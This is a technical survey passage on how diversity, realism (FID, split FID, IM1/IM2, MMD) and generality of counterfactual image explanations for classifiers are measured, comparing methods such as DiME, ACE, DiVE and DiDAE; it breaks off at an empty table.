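A classifier can have several reasons for one decision, and a single image may show only one of them. Bender and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognises blond hair. Darkening the hair in a portrait changes the decision to "not blond", and so does adding a beard. Someone who saw only the image with darker hair would conclude that the classifier works as intended. The image with the beard shows that the classifier also relies on whether the person looks male.

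Many papers on counterfactual images ask for a diverse set, but they define diversity differently. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) review the definitions in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* and describe them as numerous and sometimes conflicting. For Rodríguez and colleagues, a set is diverse if each image changes different attributes. In the ACE paper, Jeanneret and colleagues take almost the opposite view, that if one trait matters most for a class, diverse explanations should change that trait more often than any other. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses "diversity" to mean the mix of features that change within a single counterfactual.

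It helps to keep three quantities apart:

- *Variety per input*: how much the counterfactual images of one photograph differ from each other.
- *Variety per class*: how much the images synthesised for one class differ from each other.
- *Feature coverage*: the share of the features the classifier uses that at least one image reveals.

If $U$ is the set of features the classifier uses and $S$ is the set that the images reveal, then

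$$\text{feature coverage} = \frac{|S \cap U|}{|U|}$$

A person deciding whether to trust a classifier wants feature coverage, because a reason missing from the images may be the one that causes trouble later. Visual variety is useful only because it raises the chance of showing another feature. If the blond-hair classifier uses hair colour, beards and make-up, ten portraits with ten new hair colours cover only one of the three features, however different they look, while three portraits that look nearly alike could cover all three.

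Nobody knows $U$, the complete set of features a classifier uses. If we knew them all, we would have little need for the images. Researchers therefore measure how varied the images are and hope that more varied images cover more of these features. Most current result tables include no measure of diversity.

### Distances between images

*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) gives the general recipe for variety per input. Take $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ of the same input and average the distance over all pairs:

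$$\text{Diversity} = \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{dist}(c_i, c_j)$$

For patient records, the distance can be the fraction of fields that differ. This doesn't work for photographs, because two runs of a generator give slightly different values at almost every pixel. In the DiME paper, Jeanneret and colleagues instead used LPIPS, which passes both images through a pretrained network and compares the features at several layers, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity.

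The diversity score compares the images from five runs of each method per photograph, which gives ten pairs, and excludes the original photograph. It includes failed attempts because it is meant to measure how widely each method explores, so an image that never changed the classifier's decision can raise the score. LPIPS also doesn't use the classifier, so new wallpaper behind a face counts as variety just as a new reason would.

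### Distances between edits

Bender and colleagues compare what each edit changed. An encoder $e$ describes an image by a short list of meaningful attributes. For faces they used the 40 outputs of a network trained on the labels of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". With $\Delta_i = e(x) - e(x'_i)$ for the change that counterfactual $i$ makes,

$$\text{Diversity} = 1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$$

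The score is 0 if both edits change the same attributes in the same proportions and 1 if they change unrelated ones. Two edits in exactly opposite directions would score 2. Unlike the DiME protocol, this one uses only edits that changed the classifier's decision.

A small example shows how the two measures can disagree. Three numbers describe each image, one each for hair, mouth and background, and the original is $(0, 0, 0)$. Euclidean distance replaces LPIPS, and the attribute encoder uses only the numbers for hair and mouth.

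| Pair of counterfactuals | Images | Image distance | Attribute changes | Attribute-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hair edit, different backgrounds | (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) | 2.00 | (−1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 0 |
| One hair edit, one mouth edit | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 1.41 | (−1, 0) and (0, −1) | 1 |

Both pairs are far apart as images, and the pair that differs only in background is farther apart. The attribute-based score identifies the pair that shows two reasons.

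This measure also has weaknesses. If the encoder has no background attribute, the score can't reflect that a counterfactual reveals the classifier's use of the background. The cosine also doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so changes of (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) score 1 even though neither would be visible. A shared change lowers the score. If two edits both remove a smile, and one also changes the hair while the other adds glasses, the changes are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) up to sign, and the score is only 0.5.

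*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which explains a classifier that judges whether photographs are private, compares the explanations of each image with each other. It also averages them into a centroid and compares the centroids of different images. A method that gave the same five varied explanations for every photograph would do well on the first comparison and badly on the second.

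### Recall and coverage for synthesised classes

Images synthesised from scratch have no original to compare with, but one can compare them with real photographs of the class. Two measures from generative modelling do this. Let $r_1, \dots, r_M$ be the feature vectors of the real images and $g_1, \dots, g_N$ those of the generated ones. Let $B_k(a)$ be the ball around $a$ that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in its own set. Then

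$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\Bigl[r_i \in \bigcup_{j} B_k(g_j)\Bigr], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\exists j:\ g_j \in B_k(r_i)\bigr]$$

Recall uses balls around the generated images, while coverage uses balls around the real ones. The difference matters when the generated images are few or scattered. For example, if $k = 1$ and the real images are at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line, with generated images at 0.2 and 4.8, the balls around the generated images have a radius of 4.6. Together they contain every real image, so recall is 100%. The balls around the real images have a radius of 1, and those at 2 and 3 contain no generated image, so coverage is 67%.

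(Coverage in this sense is about real photographs. Feature coverage is about the classifier's reasons.)

Neither measure uses the classifier. A random sample of real photographs of the class would score close to 100% on both without explaining anything about the classifier. If a classifier recognises lawn mowers only from the side, a good set of synthesised lawn mowers should show side views and so have low recall. A low value can therefore mean either that the classifier responds to a narrow range of images or that the search keeps returning to the same image.

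The generator's settings also affect recall. Dhariwal and Nichol's recall fell as they strengthened classifier guidance, and something similar can happen without a classifier. In *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching*, Saied and Fleuret (2026) multiplied a flow model's velocity by a constant during sampling. They chose the constant by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. For one large model sampled in 25 steps, the constant with the best FID was higher than the constant with the best score on a variant of FID. The higher constant made individual images more realistic but lowered recall. Tuning a generator for image quality alone may therefore reduce variety before the classifier is used.

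### DiME against ACE

The best-known comparison of variety per input uses pairwise LPIPS on CelebA faces. DiME scored 0.213, DiVE scored 0.044, and a variant of DiVE that divides the latent space into groups scored 0.086. The order is surprising because DiVE explicitly penalises similar explanations, while DiME relies entirely on random noise during sampling. Part of the gap probably comes from the generators, since DiVE's autoencoder loses fine detail, and differences in fine detail between runs increase LPIPS.

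A year later, Jeanneret and colleagues ran the same test on ACE and got 0.110, about half of DiME's score. They explain that DiME corrupts the photograph much more, which gives the diffusion model more opportunity to fill in something new. The settings in the two papers fit this explanation, since DiME adds noise up to step 60 of 200 and ACE up to step 5 of 50. When Jeanneret and colleagues varied the noise and the number of denoising steps in ACE's refinement stage, its score rose to 0.144.

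Jeanneret and colleagues object that DiME's remaining lead comes partly from changes to regions that should stay the same, such as the background. The worked example above shows that such changes would raise the LPIPS score. But they don't report how much of the 0.213 comes from these regions, and the objection also applies to their own improvement, because varying the noise adds variety whether or not the classifier responds to it. They also switched off ACE's final restoration step to make the comparison fair to DiME. With that step on, ACE's images would presumably vary less.

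The attribute-based scores of Bender and colleagues partly test whether DiME's lead comes only from differences in the background. The CelebA attributes mostly describe the person, so a lead that came only from the background should disappear. For a smile classifier the lead remains, with DiME scoring 42.4 and ACE 19.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. It is smaller for a blond-hair classifier, where DiME scores 51.9 and ACE 46.6. On microscope images of tissue, ACE leads with 18.6 to DiME's 8.3.

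So background alone doesn't explain DiME's lead on faces, but its images may not show more reasons. A run that happens to change the hairstyle while removing a smile also counts as different in attribute space, even though the smile classifier may not use hair. The phrase "regions that should not change" also assumes we already know what the classifier uses, and some classifiers do use the background. One could find out whether two DiME images show different reasons by adding each difference between them separately to the original photograph and checking whether the classifier's score changes.

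### Random seeds and diversity penalties

Changing the random seed is the easiest way to produce varied images, and it is the only one DiME and ACE use. Neither method steers a second run away from the reason the first run found. If one feature is much easier to change than the others, most runs will probably change it.

For latent edits $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$, DiVE's penalty for similarity is

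$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} \left(\frac{\epsilon_i^\top \epsilon_j}{\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert\,\lVert\epsilon_j\rVert}\right)^2}$$

The term in brackets is the cosine between two edits, so the penalty is zero when all edits are perpendicular. Because the cosine is squared, the penalty is the same for two opposite edits as for two identical ones, which makes sense if "more hair" and "less hair" are the same reason.

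Perpendicular edits can still show the same reason. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that several latent variables may be needed to represent all the variations of a smile, so DiVE could return several perpendicular edits that all change the smile. To prevent this, they use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each latent dimension, and each pair of dimensions, affects the classifier's output. A clustering algorithm groups dimensions that act together, and each explanation may change only the dimensions in its own group. Because the groups don't overlap, the edits are perpendicular and the penalty is unnecessary.

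Rodríguez and colleagues tested this on a classifier for "young" by counting non-trivial explanations, those that change the classifier's decision without changing the attribute it is meant to detect. DiVE with the penalty reached 43.5% and the grouped version 51.1%. An earlier method with the same kind of autoencoder reached 34.6%, so part of DiVE's result comes from the autoencoder. This percentage is closer than LPIPS to what a user wants, but it doesn't measure feature coverage either, because all the non-trivial explanations could expose the same bias. They acknowledge that one explanation per group may leave out important ones, and suggest asking for more groups.

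Network inversion varies the images within a class by encoding the label as a random vector. Infinitely many vectors can encode the same class, and in principle each can produce a different image. The generator could still learn to ignore the differences between vectors and produce one image per class, so its loss includes similarity terms to discourage this. Like DiVE's penalty, these terms reward differences whether or not they matter to the classifier.

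### Global Counterfactual Directions

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, look for a handful of latent directions that work on every photograph. They use a diffusion autoencoder, which splits an image into a noise code for small details and a short semantic code, typically 512 numbers, for nearly everything else. Their method needs only the classifier's outputs and a single source photograph:

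1. Make many small random changes to the semantic code of the source photograph and decode each into an image.
2. Record the classifier's score for each image and its LPIPS distance from the original.
3. Train a small network to predict both numbers from the code. This network has gradients even if the classifier's are out of reach.
4. Combine the two predictions into one loss, which is low when the decision changes and the image stays similar. The gradient of this loss gives the *g-direction*.
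5. Compute the matrix of second derivatives of the same loss. Its eigenvectors, sorted by the size of their eigenvalues, are the *h-directions*.

To explain a new photograph, Sobieski and Biecek move its code along one direction, try 128 step sizes and keep the image with the lowest loss. They expect the h-directions to affect different attributes because these directions are perpendicular to each other.

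LPIPS was measured on 128 images per task, first between the g-direction's image and the h-directions' images, then among the h-directions' images. CelebA-HQ is a version of CelebA with larger images.

| | CelebA-HQ, age | CelebA-HQ, smile | CelebA, age | CelebA, smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, g-direction | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Flip rate, best h-direction | 94.4% | 91.4% | 91.2% | 95.1% |
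| LPIPS, g-direction against h-directions | 0.273 | 0.183 | 0.206 | 0.164 |
| LPIPS among h-directions | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.271 | 0.191 |

All eight diversity values are higher than ACE's 0.144. On CelebA, the dataset used to test DiME, some are higher than DiME's 0.213 and some are lower. The comparison is rough because one protocol compares repeated runs and the other compares directions.

Some of the extra variety may come from images that explain nothing because they don't flip the classifier's decision. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, the three best h-directions had flip rates of 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7%. The best h-direction also preserved the face less well than the g-direction, with an average similarity to the original of 0.825 compared with 0.880. Sobieski and Biecek describe a trade-off between diversity and the overall quality of the explanations.

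It's also doubtful that perpendicular directions show different reasons. For the smile classifier, the h-directions all alter the cheeks and mouth, but in different ways. A user might reasonably count these as versions of one reason, even though this task has the highest LPIPS in the table. For age, the directions affect skin tone, eyes and the type of glasses, which look more like separate cues.

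A single direction can also change different people in different ways. One g-direction for age changed the skin and mouth of a woman but the upper lip of two men, perhaps because older men in the data more often have moustaches. Comparing the explanations across people therefore reveals more than one cue, even though each person gets only one explanation. Using a different source photograph also adds variety. Directions computed from five other sources each flipped the classifier's decision on about 96% of the images, and they changed the faces in visibly different ways.

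### Locking out earlier changes

The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2025, generates counterfactuals one after another. Each new search may only move in directions that differ from the earlier edits, both in latent space and in the pixels. If the first counterfactual removed a bow tie, the second must change something else. On a smile classifier, one counterfactual added heavy make-up over the smile, and another left the smile untouched but added a dark outline around the face. SCE usually finds only one or two distinct counterfactuals per photograph.

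On a synthetic dataset, replacing the lock with random variation cut SCE's diversity score from 95.5 to 7.4 but had much less effect on retraining. Retraining the classifier with the help of SCE's images removed 93.4% of its errors with the lock and 89.9% without it. The dataset has one dominant false cue, the brightness of the background, so the first counterfactual presumably exposed most of what was wrong. Classifiers with several hidden flaws should benefit more from a second explanation.

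Bender and colleagues note in an October 2026 paper that the lock works only for features that occupy different parts of the image. A change in overall lighting overlaps with every other feature, so locking out one tends to block the other. Their replacement, DiDAE, edits along one direction at a time from a fixed dictionary of visual concepts, which may overlap in the image. They contrast DiDAE with methods that have a single edit direction per classifier. They count Global Counterfactual Directions among these, which fits its g-direction but overlooks its h-directions.

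### Searching a dictionary for the classifier's reasons

DiDAE also comes closer to measuring feature coverage than any of the variety scores, because it can search a whole dictionary for the entries a classifier uses. In one experiment, the dictionary had 6,144 directions extracted from the image-text model CLIP. A sparse linear fit of the classifier's output first discards most of them. DiDAE then edits photographs along each remaining direction, runs the edited images through the real classifier, and counts how often the decision changes. It counts a change only if re-encoding the edited image confirms that the intended concept moved the right way.

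Bender and colleagues applied this to a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The dictionary entry that these photographs activate most strongly is "trains", which doesn't help distinguish the two classes. Using the ranking, they instead found directions that change the body of the car, which are legitimate evidence. They also found two directions that are not legitimate evidence, graffiti and a view down a receding railway track. The track direction had 40 confirmed flips.

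The result is a list of tested reasons, but it still doesn't provide the denominator needed to calculate feature coverage. A feature that is missing from the dictionary, or that the linear fit discards, never gets tested. In the freight-car example, earlier research had documented only graffiti as a false cue for that class, so a method could have found every documented false cue and still missed the track.

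## Image quality: how realism is scored, and what the score misses

Pictures are useful as explanations only if people can see what is in them, so most papers also score how closely the images resemble photographs. Jeanneret and colleagues add that if an edit leaves artefacts, nobody can tell whether the classifier's decision flipped because of the object that appeared or because the image no longer looks like the training data. The usual score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares whole sets of images and works badly for edited photographs in particular.

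### Fréchet Inception Distance

To compute FID, one runs a set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception-v3, an older classifier trained on ImageNet, and records 2,048 features for each image. The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features describe each set. FID is the distance between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Bigl(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\bigl(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g\bigr)^{1/2}\Bigr)$$

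Suppose there were only one feature, with mean 0 and variance 1 for the real images and mean 1 and variance 4 for the generated ones. Then

$$\mathrm{FID} = (0 - 1)^2 + 1 + 4 - 2\sqrt{1 \cdot 4} = 2$$

Half of this comes from the shift in the mean and half from the wider spread. Two identical sets score 0, and lower is better.

FID measures both image quality and diversity, so a hundred copies of one flawless photograph would score badly. Dhariwal and Nichol chose it as their main measure because it captures both, but a poor score could therefore come from ugly images or from repetitive ones. FID also doesn't measure whether each output matches its input. Hvilshøj and colleagues warn that a good generator could get a low (good) FID with realistic pictures unrelated to the photographs it was given.

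### Why FID values rarely transfer between papers

FID depends on the number of images. Two samples from the same distribution have slightly different means, and FID squares this difference, so it always adds to the score. With $n$ images in each set, a feature of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $2\sigma^2/n$ on average. If all 2,048 features had a variance of 1, the difference in means alone would add about 4.1 with 1,000 images per set and about 0.08 with 50,000. The covariance is even harder to estimate, and Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, note that it takes far more than 2,048 images. Even with large samples, FID varies slightly between runs. Saied and Fleuret generated 50,000 images twice with the same settings and got FIDs of 12.5 and 12.7.

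FID also depends on which features are used to compute it. Väth and colleagues used 64 features instead of 2,048, with 300 images per classifier in their main results. In their software library, this setting uses an early layer of Inception, which responds mostly to colours and simple textures. They found the robust classifier's images less realistic than most others, but that result may depend little on the shapes of the animals. Hvilshøj and colleagues worked with images too small for Inception, so they took 256 features from a network identical to the classifier being explained. When they changed the range of pixel values and retrained the network to match, the FID of the same digit images fell by about half.

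FID also depends on the reference set. Dhariwal and Nichol recomputed other groups' scores wherever they could, because some papers had used arbitrary subsets of the training images and because small differences in code change the result. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, show how much the content of the reference set matters. They generated images for the captions of COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, using between 15 and 50 denoising steps. Images made with more steps scored higher on a model that predicts human preferences, but their FID was worse.

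To find out why, Lee and Kim split FID into contributions from perpendicular directions in feature space, which add up to the total. One direction, running from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single object, accounted for 24% of the FID at 50 steps and two thirds of the increase. The generated images had drifted towards simpler compositions than COCO's, and with some other reference sets, extra steps had the opposite effect on FID. A class-synthesis method that generates a single clean lawn mower would presumably get a worse FID against busy garden scenes than against catalogue photographs, regardless of image quality.

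These differences can reverse a ranking. In the ACE paper, ACE beat DiME on the CelebA-HQ smile task, with a split FID (explained below) of 20.2 against 27.7. When *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* reran both methods on the same task, DiME scored 26.8 and ACE 38.2. ACE's flip rate was 77.5% in the rerun but at least 95% in its own paper, so the settings evidently differed.

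### Copied pixels and split FID

Unlike images made from scratch, counterfactual images start as the photographs they are compared with, so a method can get a good FID by changing very little. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would have an FID of exactly 0, and one that alters only a few pixels comes close to 0. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* describes a strong bias towards such methods, and *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) gives the same warning.

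Many papers, including *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (the FastDiME paper, 2023), compute FID only on counterfactuals that changed the classifier's decision. This excludes unchanged photographs but still includes adversarial examples, which change the decision while leaving nearly every pixel the same.

In the ACE paper, Jeanneret and colleagues proposed *split FID*:

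1. Divide the photographs into two sets.
2. Generate counterfactuals for one set.
3. Compute FID between these counterfactuals and the untouched photographs in the other set.
4. Repeat the procedure ten times and average the results.

No counterfactual is then compared with a set that contains its original. The evidence comes from switching off parts of ACE. The unrefined image is what ACE's attack produces before the final denoising and restoration. In the table, the last column for each task gives the difference between the two scores.

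| Version of ACE | Smile: FID | Split FID | Difference | Age: FID | Split FID | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrefined image | 1.87 | 4.63 | 2.76 | 3.93 | 6.71 | 2.78 |
| Denoised in few steps, nothing restored | 8.31 | 10.30 | 1.99 | 7.10 | 9.09 | 1.99 |
| Denoised in all steps, nothing restored | 2.64 | 4.61 | 1.97 | 4.23 | 6.20 | 1.97 |
| Full method | 1.27 | 3.97 | 2.70 | 2.08 | 4.62 | 2.54 |

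The unrefined images that Jeanneret and colleagues point to contain visible artefacts, yet they have a better FID than the version denoised in all steps (1.87 against 2.64, where lower is better). On split FID the order reverses, but for smiles the margin is very thin (4.63 against 4.61), well within the kind of noise that Saied and Fleuret measured. The reversal for age is more convincing (6.71 against 6.20).

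The differences between the two scores are better evidence. Split FID is always higher, partly because it uses fewer images and partly because two sets of real photographs never match exactly. These causes alone should produce about the same difference in every row. But the difference is almost exactly 2.0 for the two versions that pass every pixel through the diffusion model, and between 2.5 and 2.8 for the two that keep many original pixels. So copying seems to have lowered the ordinary FID by 0.5 to 0.8, which is a lot compared with the full method's FID of 1.27.

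Split FID avoids comparing an image with itself, but a method that returns every photograph unchanged still gets about the best score available, because those photographs are real. On smiles, ACE's unrefined images score better on split FID than DiME's finished ones (4.63 versus 4.89, where lower is better).

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), which introduced DVCE, uses a stricter design for ImageNet. It divides the classes into two groups, so that the photographs to be edited and the reference images come from different classes. Unedited photographs from one group score 41.5 on average against training images from the other. A method that leaves the photographs unchanged therefore scores about 41.5 instead of 0, and a method can improve on that score only by making the photographs look more like the other group's images.

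*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) builds a similar baseline into the score. Its method edits anomalous images until a detector classifies them as normal. The score is the FID between the edited and normal images, divided by the FID between the anomalous and normal images. At 100%, the edited images are as far from the normal ones as the anomalies were. The paper aims for 50% to 100% rather than the lowest possible score, on the grounds that an image much closer to normal would have lost the harmless features of the original.

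### Two measures called sFID

In papers on counterfactual images, "sFID" usually means split FID, as it does in the papers on ACE, FastDiME, latent diffusion counterfactuals and causally guided steering. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) also describes a split, though it cites the 2017 paper that introduced plain FID. The procedures differ slightly. The ACE paper averages ten repetitions, *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* swaps the roles of two halves and averages both results, and the region-constraint paper averages over several folds.

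In papers on image generation, such as those by Dhariwal and Nichol and by Saied and Fleuret, "sFID" instead means *spatial FID*. This measure, from Nash and colleagues, uses Inception features that preserve spatial information, while ordinary FID averages over all positions. A face with its eyes and mouth in the wrong places should do worse on spatial FID. The measure doesn't correct for copied pixels, so sFID scores from these papers aren't comparable with those from counterfactual papers.

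### IM1 and IM2

Two other realism measures use autoencoders instead of a pretrained classifier. An autoencoder trained on pictures of one class usually reconstructs that class better than others. For a counterfactual $c$ that moves an image from class $p$ to class $q$, Hvilshøj and colleagues give

$$\mathrm{IM1}(c) = \frac{\lVert c - AE_q(c) \rVert^2}{\lVert c - AE_p(c) \rVert^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \mathrm{IM2}(c) = \frac{\lVert AE_q(c) - AE(c) \rVert^2}{\lVert c \rVert_1 + \epsilon}$$

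where $AE_q$ and $AE_p$ are autoencoders trained on one class each, $AE$ is one trained on all classes, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A low IM1 means that the image looks more like the target class than the original class. A low IM2 means that the target-class autoencoder and the general one reconstruct it in nearly the same way.

They applied both measures, and FID on their 256 features, to the three methods on which they tested the oracle score. The generative network's images looked the most realistic on all three datasets. In the FakeMNIST dataset, only a strip of ten pixels determines the label.

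| Dataset | Method | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeMNIST | Pixel gradients | 1.22 | 0.49 | 252.5 |
| | Gradients with autoencoder | 1.03 | 1.23 | 310.0 |
| | Generative network | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| MNIST digits | Pixel gradients | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50.2 |
| | Gradients with autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308.4 |
| | Generative network | 0.88 | 0.17 | 90.7 |
| CelebA-HQ faces | Pixel gradients | 0.98 | 0.47 | 205.6 |
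| | Gradients with autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484.1 |
| | Generative network | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98.4 |

All three measures rank the right method first on FakeMNIST. The correct edit there changes only ten pixels, so FID's bias towards small edits doesn't distort the ranking. On real digits, FID wrongly ranks the sparse, adversarial-looking edits first, while IM1 and IM2 still rank the generative network first. On faces, FID ranks the methods correctly, but IM1 and IM2 hardly distinguish them and score the pixel edits slightly better. Autoencoders trained on two kinds of face probably reconstruct either kind about equally well, which would keep the ratio in IM1 close to 1 for any image.

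The generative method also explains a different classifier than the other two methods do, because its own network is also the classifier. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the differences, and present the experiment as a test of the measures rather than the methods.

Individual IM1 and IM2 scores can disagree with how realistic an image looks. A "1" edited into a 7 scored twice as well on IM1 as a "1" edited into a 0, though the two looked equally realistic. An almost black image scored better on IM2 than a legible 8, and darkening images generally improves their IM2 scores. IM2 also depends on the range of pixel values. The autoencoder-guided method scored 0.53 with one range and the generative network scored 1.47 with another, so a reader comparing two papers could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which method is better.

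Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting realism together with a check on what changed. For datasets with several labels per image, they propose the *Label Variation Score*. It uses a separate classifier $o_l$ for each label $l$ and averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions, between its predictions before and after the edit:

$$\mathrm{LVS}_l = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} d_{\mathrm{JS}}\bigl[o_l(x) \,\Vert\, o_l(x')\bigr]$$

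On FakeMNIST, the generative network scored high for the label in the strip and zero for the digit, as it should. The two gradient methods altered the digit as well as the strip.

### Alternatives to Inception features

Inception learned its features from ImageNet, which consists mostly of animals and objects, but many counterfactual papers test on faces. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reviews the evidence that this mismatch matters. On a dataset of face photographs, FID rated diffusion models less favorably than people did, and it was sensitive to whether the generated images had the same mix of ImageNet classes as the real ones. *DISSECT* raises a similar concern about its synthetic shapes and skin images, so it also measures realism by how well a trained classifier can tell real images from generated ones.

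One remedy is to keep FID's formula but apply it to features from a different network. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), a 2023 study found that Inception features agree poorly with human judgements of modern generators and recommended DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) uses DINOv2 as its main feature space and includes Inception-based FID only for comparison with other work.

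Another remedy replaces the Gaussian distance with the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r, r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g, g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r, g)]$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two images' features, $r$ and $r'$ are real images, and $g$ and $g'$ are generated ones. It doesn't assume that the features are Gaussian, and it has an unbiased estimator, which removes the sample-size bias, as *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) notes. With Inception features the measure is KID, and with CLIP features it is CMMD.

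Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against relying on Inception alone. They trained image generators to minimise FID itself and reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet. Real validation photographs score 1.68 against the training set, so by FID the generated images are more realistic than photographs. In a preference study, people still chose the photographs more often than images from the best generator tested.

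Yang and colleagues propose dividing each distance by the validation photographs' score in the same feature space, so that real photographs score 1, and averaging this ratio over six networks. The table shows one generator before and after training on different features. None of the training used CLIP, so the CLIP column is an independent check. SigLIP, like CLIP, matches images with text.

| Images | FID | Ratio with CLIP features | Average ratio over six networks |
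|---|---|---|---|
| Validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generator before training | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Trained on Inception features | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| Trained on SigLIP features | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |

Training on SigLIP features more than doubled the FID but improved both other scores, and Yang and colleagues report that the resulting images show better object structure. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an even clearer example of FID failing. It learns a single noise pattern that, added to a generator's output, lowers FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but leaves visible artefacts. The pattern is in effect an adversarial example for FID. Inception is an ImageNet classifier, so an adversarial edit against a similar classifier might also shift Inception's features in a way that lowers FID, though none of these experiments tested that.

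Newer features can also bias the score. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports that its sampler had the lowest DINOv2 distance in all nine settings but not the lowest CMMD in one of them. The generator in that setting works in a space built on DINOv2 features, so the paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure there. By the same reasoning, the network used to score a generative explanation should differ from both the classifier under test and the network whose features the generator uses. Lee and Kim also found that the preference for COCO-like compositions persists with DINOv2, so changing the network doesn't remove the dependence on the reference set.

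### Realistic images can hide the classifier

A strong generative prior produces natural images regardless of what the classifier has learned, so a good realism score may reflect only the prior. In an extreme case, Väth and colleagues got recognisable animals from an untrained network.

ACE shows how a prior can change what the images explain. Its search minimises

$$L\bigl(F_\tau(x'),\, y'\bigr) + \lambda\, d(x', x)$$

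where $F_\tau$ is ACE's noising and denoising filter, and $L$ is the classification loss on the result. The search therefore explains the classifier with a filter in front of it. Jeanneret and colleagues describe this as making the classifier robust without changing its weights. But the people who use the classifier run it without the filter. If it responds to faint high-frequency patterns, that weakness is real, and the filter is there to keep it out of the picture.

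The causally guided method also penalises changes to features that correlate with the label without causing it. As the penalty grew, the flip rate and COUT both fell steadily. The paper concludes that many of the flips at low penalties came from spurious shortcuts. Someone auditing the classifier, however, would want the images to reveal those shortcuts. One of the paper's examples is an ACE edit that makes a woman look older to the classifier by putting dark patches on her chin. The paper calls this an artefact of the correlation between beards and age in men. If the classifier does treat a dark chin as a sign of age, the edit has exposed a real flaw, even though it looks wrong.

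In the same paper, GPT-4o, a vision-language model, rated the images from 1 to 10 on validity, sparsity, proximity and realism. Its instructions were to base the sparsity score partly on whether the changes were causally relevant. A judge following those instructions would mark down the dark chin even if it was the true reason for the classifier's decision.

The counterargument is that images made without a prior are unrecognisable, as with the static-like digits of Pattichis and colleagues. A prior doesn't necessarily conceal flaws in the classifier, either. From ACE's images, Jeanneret and colleagues suspected that their age classifier relied on frowning and their smile classifier on high cheekbones. They photographed one person with and without a frown, and the prediction changed between young and old. The smile classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and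 red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. These tests covered very few people, but they used real photographs rather than generated images.

The prior is needed, but FID doesn't measure how much of the image it supplied. Bender and colleagues treat realism as one of three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. The classifier must also assign the target class to realistic images close to the counterfactual, and the change $x - x'$ must run along the direction $w$ in which the classifier's decision changes locally, so that $\lvert\cos(x - x', w)\rvert \approx 1$. A realistic portrait of a different person could meet the first two conditions but would fail the third, because most of the difference between two faces is irrelevant to the classifier's decision. Bender and colleagues concede that nobody can check these conditions directly on real images, so they use their non-adversarial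 rate instead.

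## Generality: which classifiers can a method explain?

Papers often present a method as working on any classifier, but this can mean very different things. Augustin and colleagues mean any classifier whose gradients are available, which doesn't help someone who can only send images to a company's server and read the answers. Four questions make such claims checkable:

- Does the method need the classifier's gradients, or only its outputs?
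- Must someone train a generator, or part of one, for each new classifier?
- Does the method need a robust classifier, or one trained on noisy images?
- Does it work on convolutional networks, on transformers, and on inputs other than images?

The table below gives the answers for ten methods, three of which need an introduction. MACO synthesises images for a class without a generative model (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023, *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*). TIME edits photographs with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. FeatInv turns a classifier's internal features back into an image (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025). The entries for DiME, ACE and TIME rely on comparisons by Sobieski and Biecek and by Bender and Morik (2026, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*).

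| Method | Needs from the classifier | Training for each new classifier | Classifiers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
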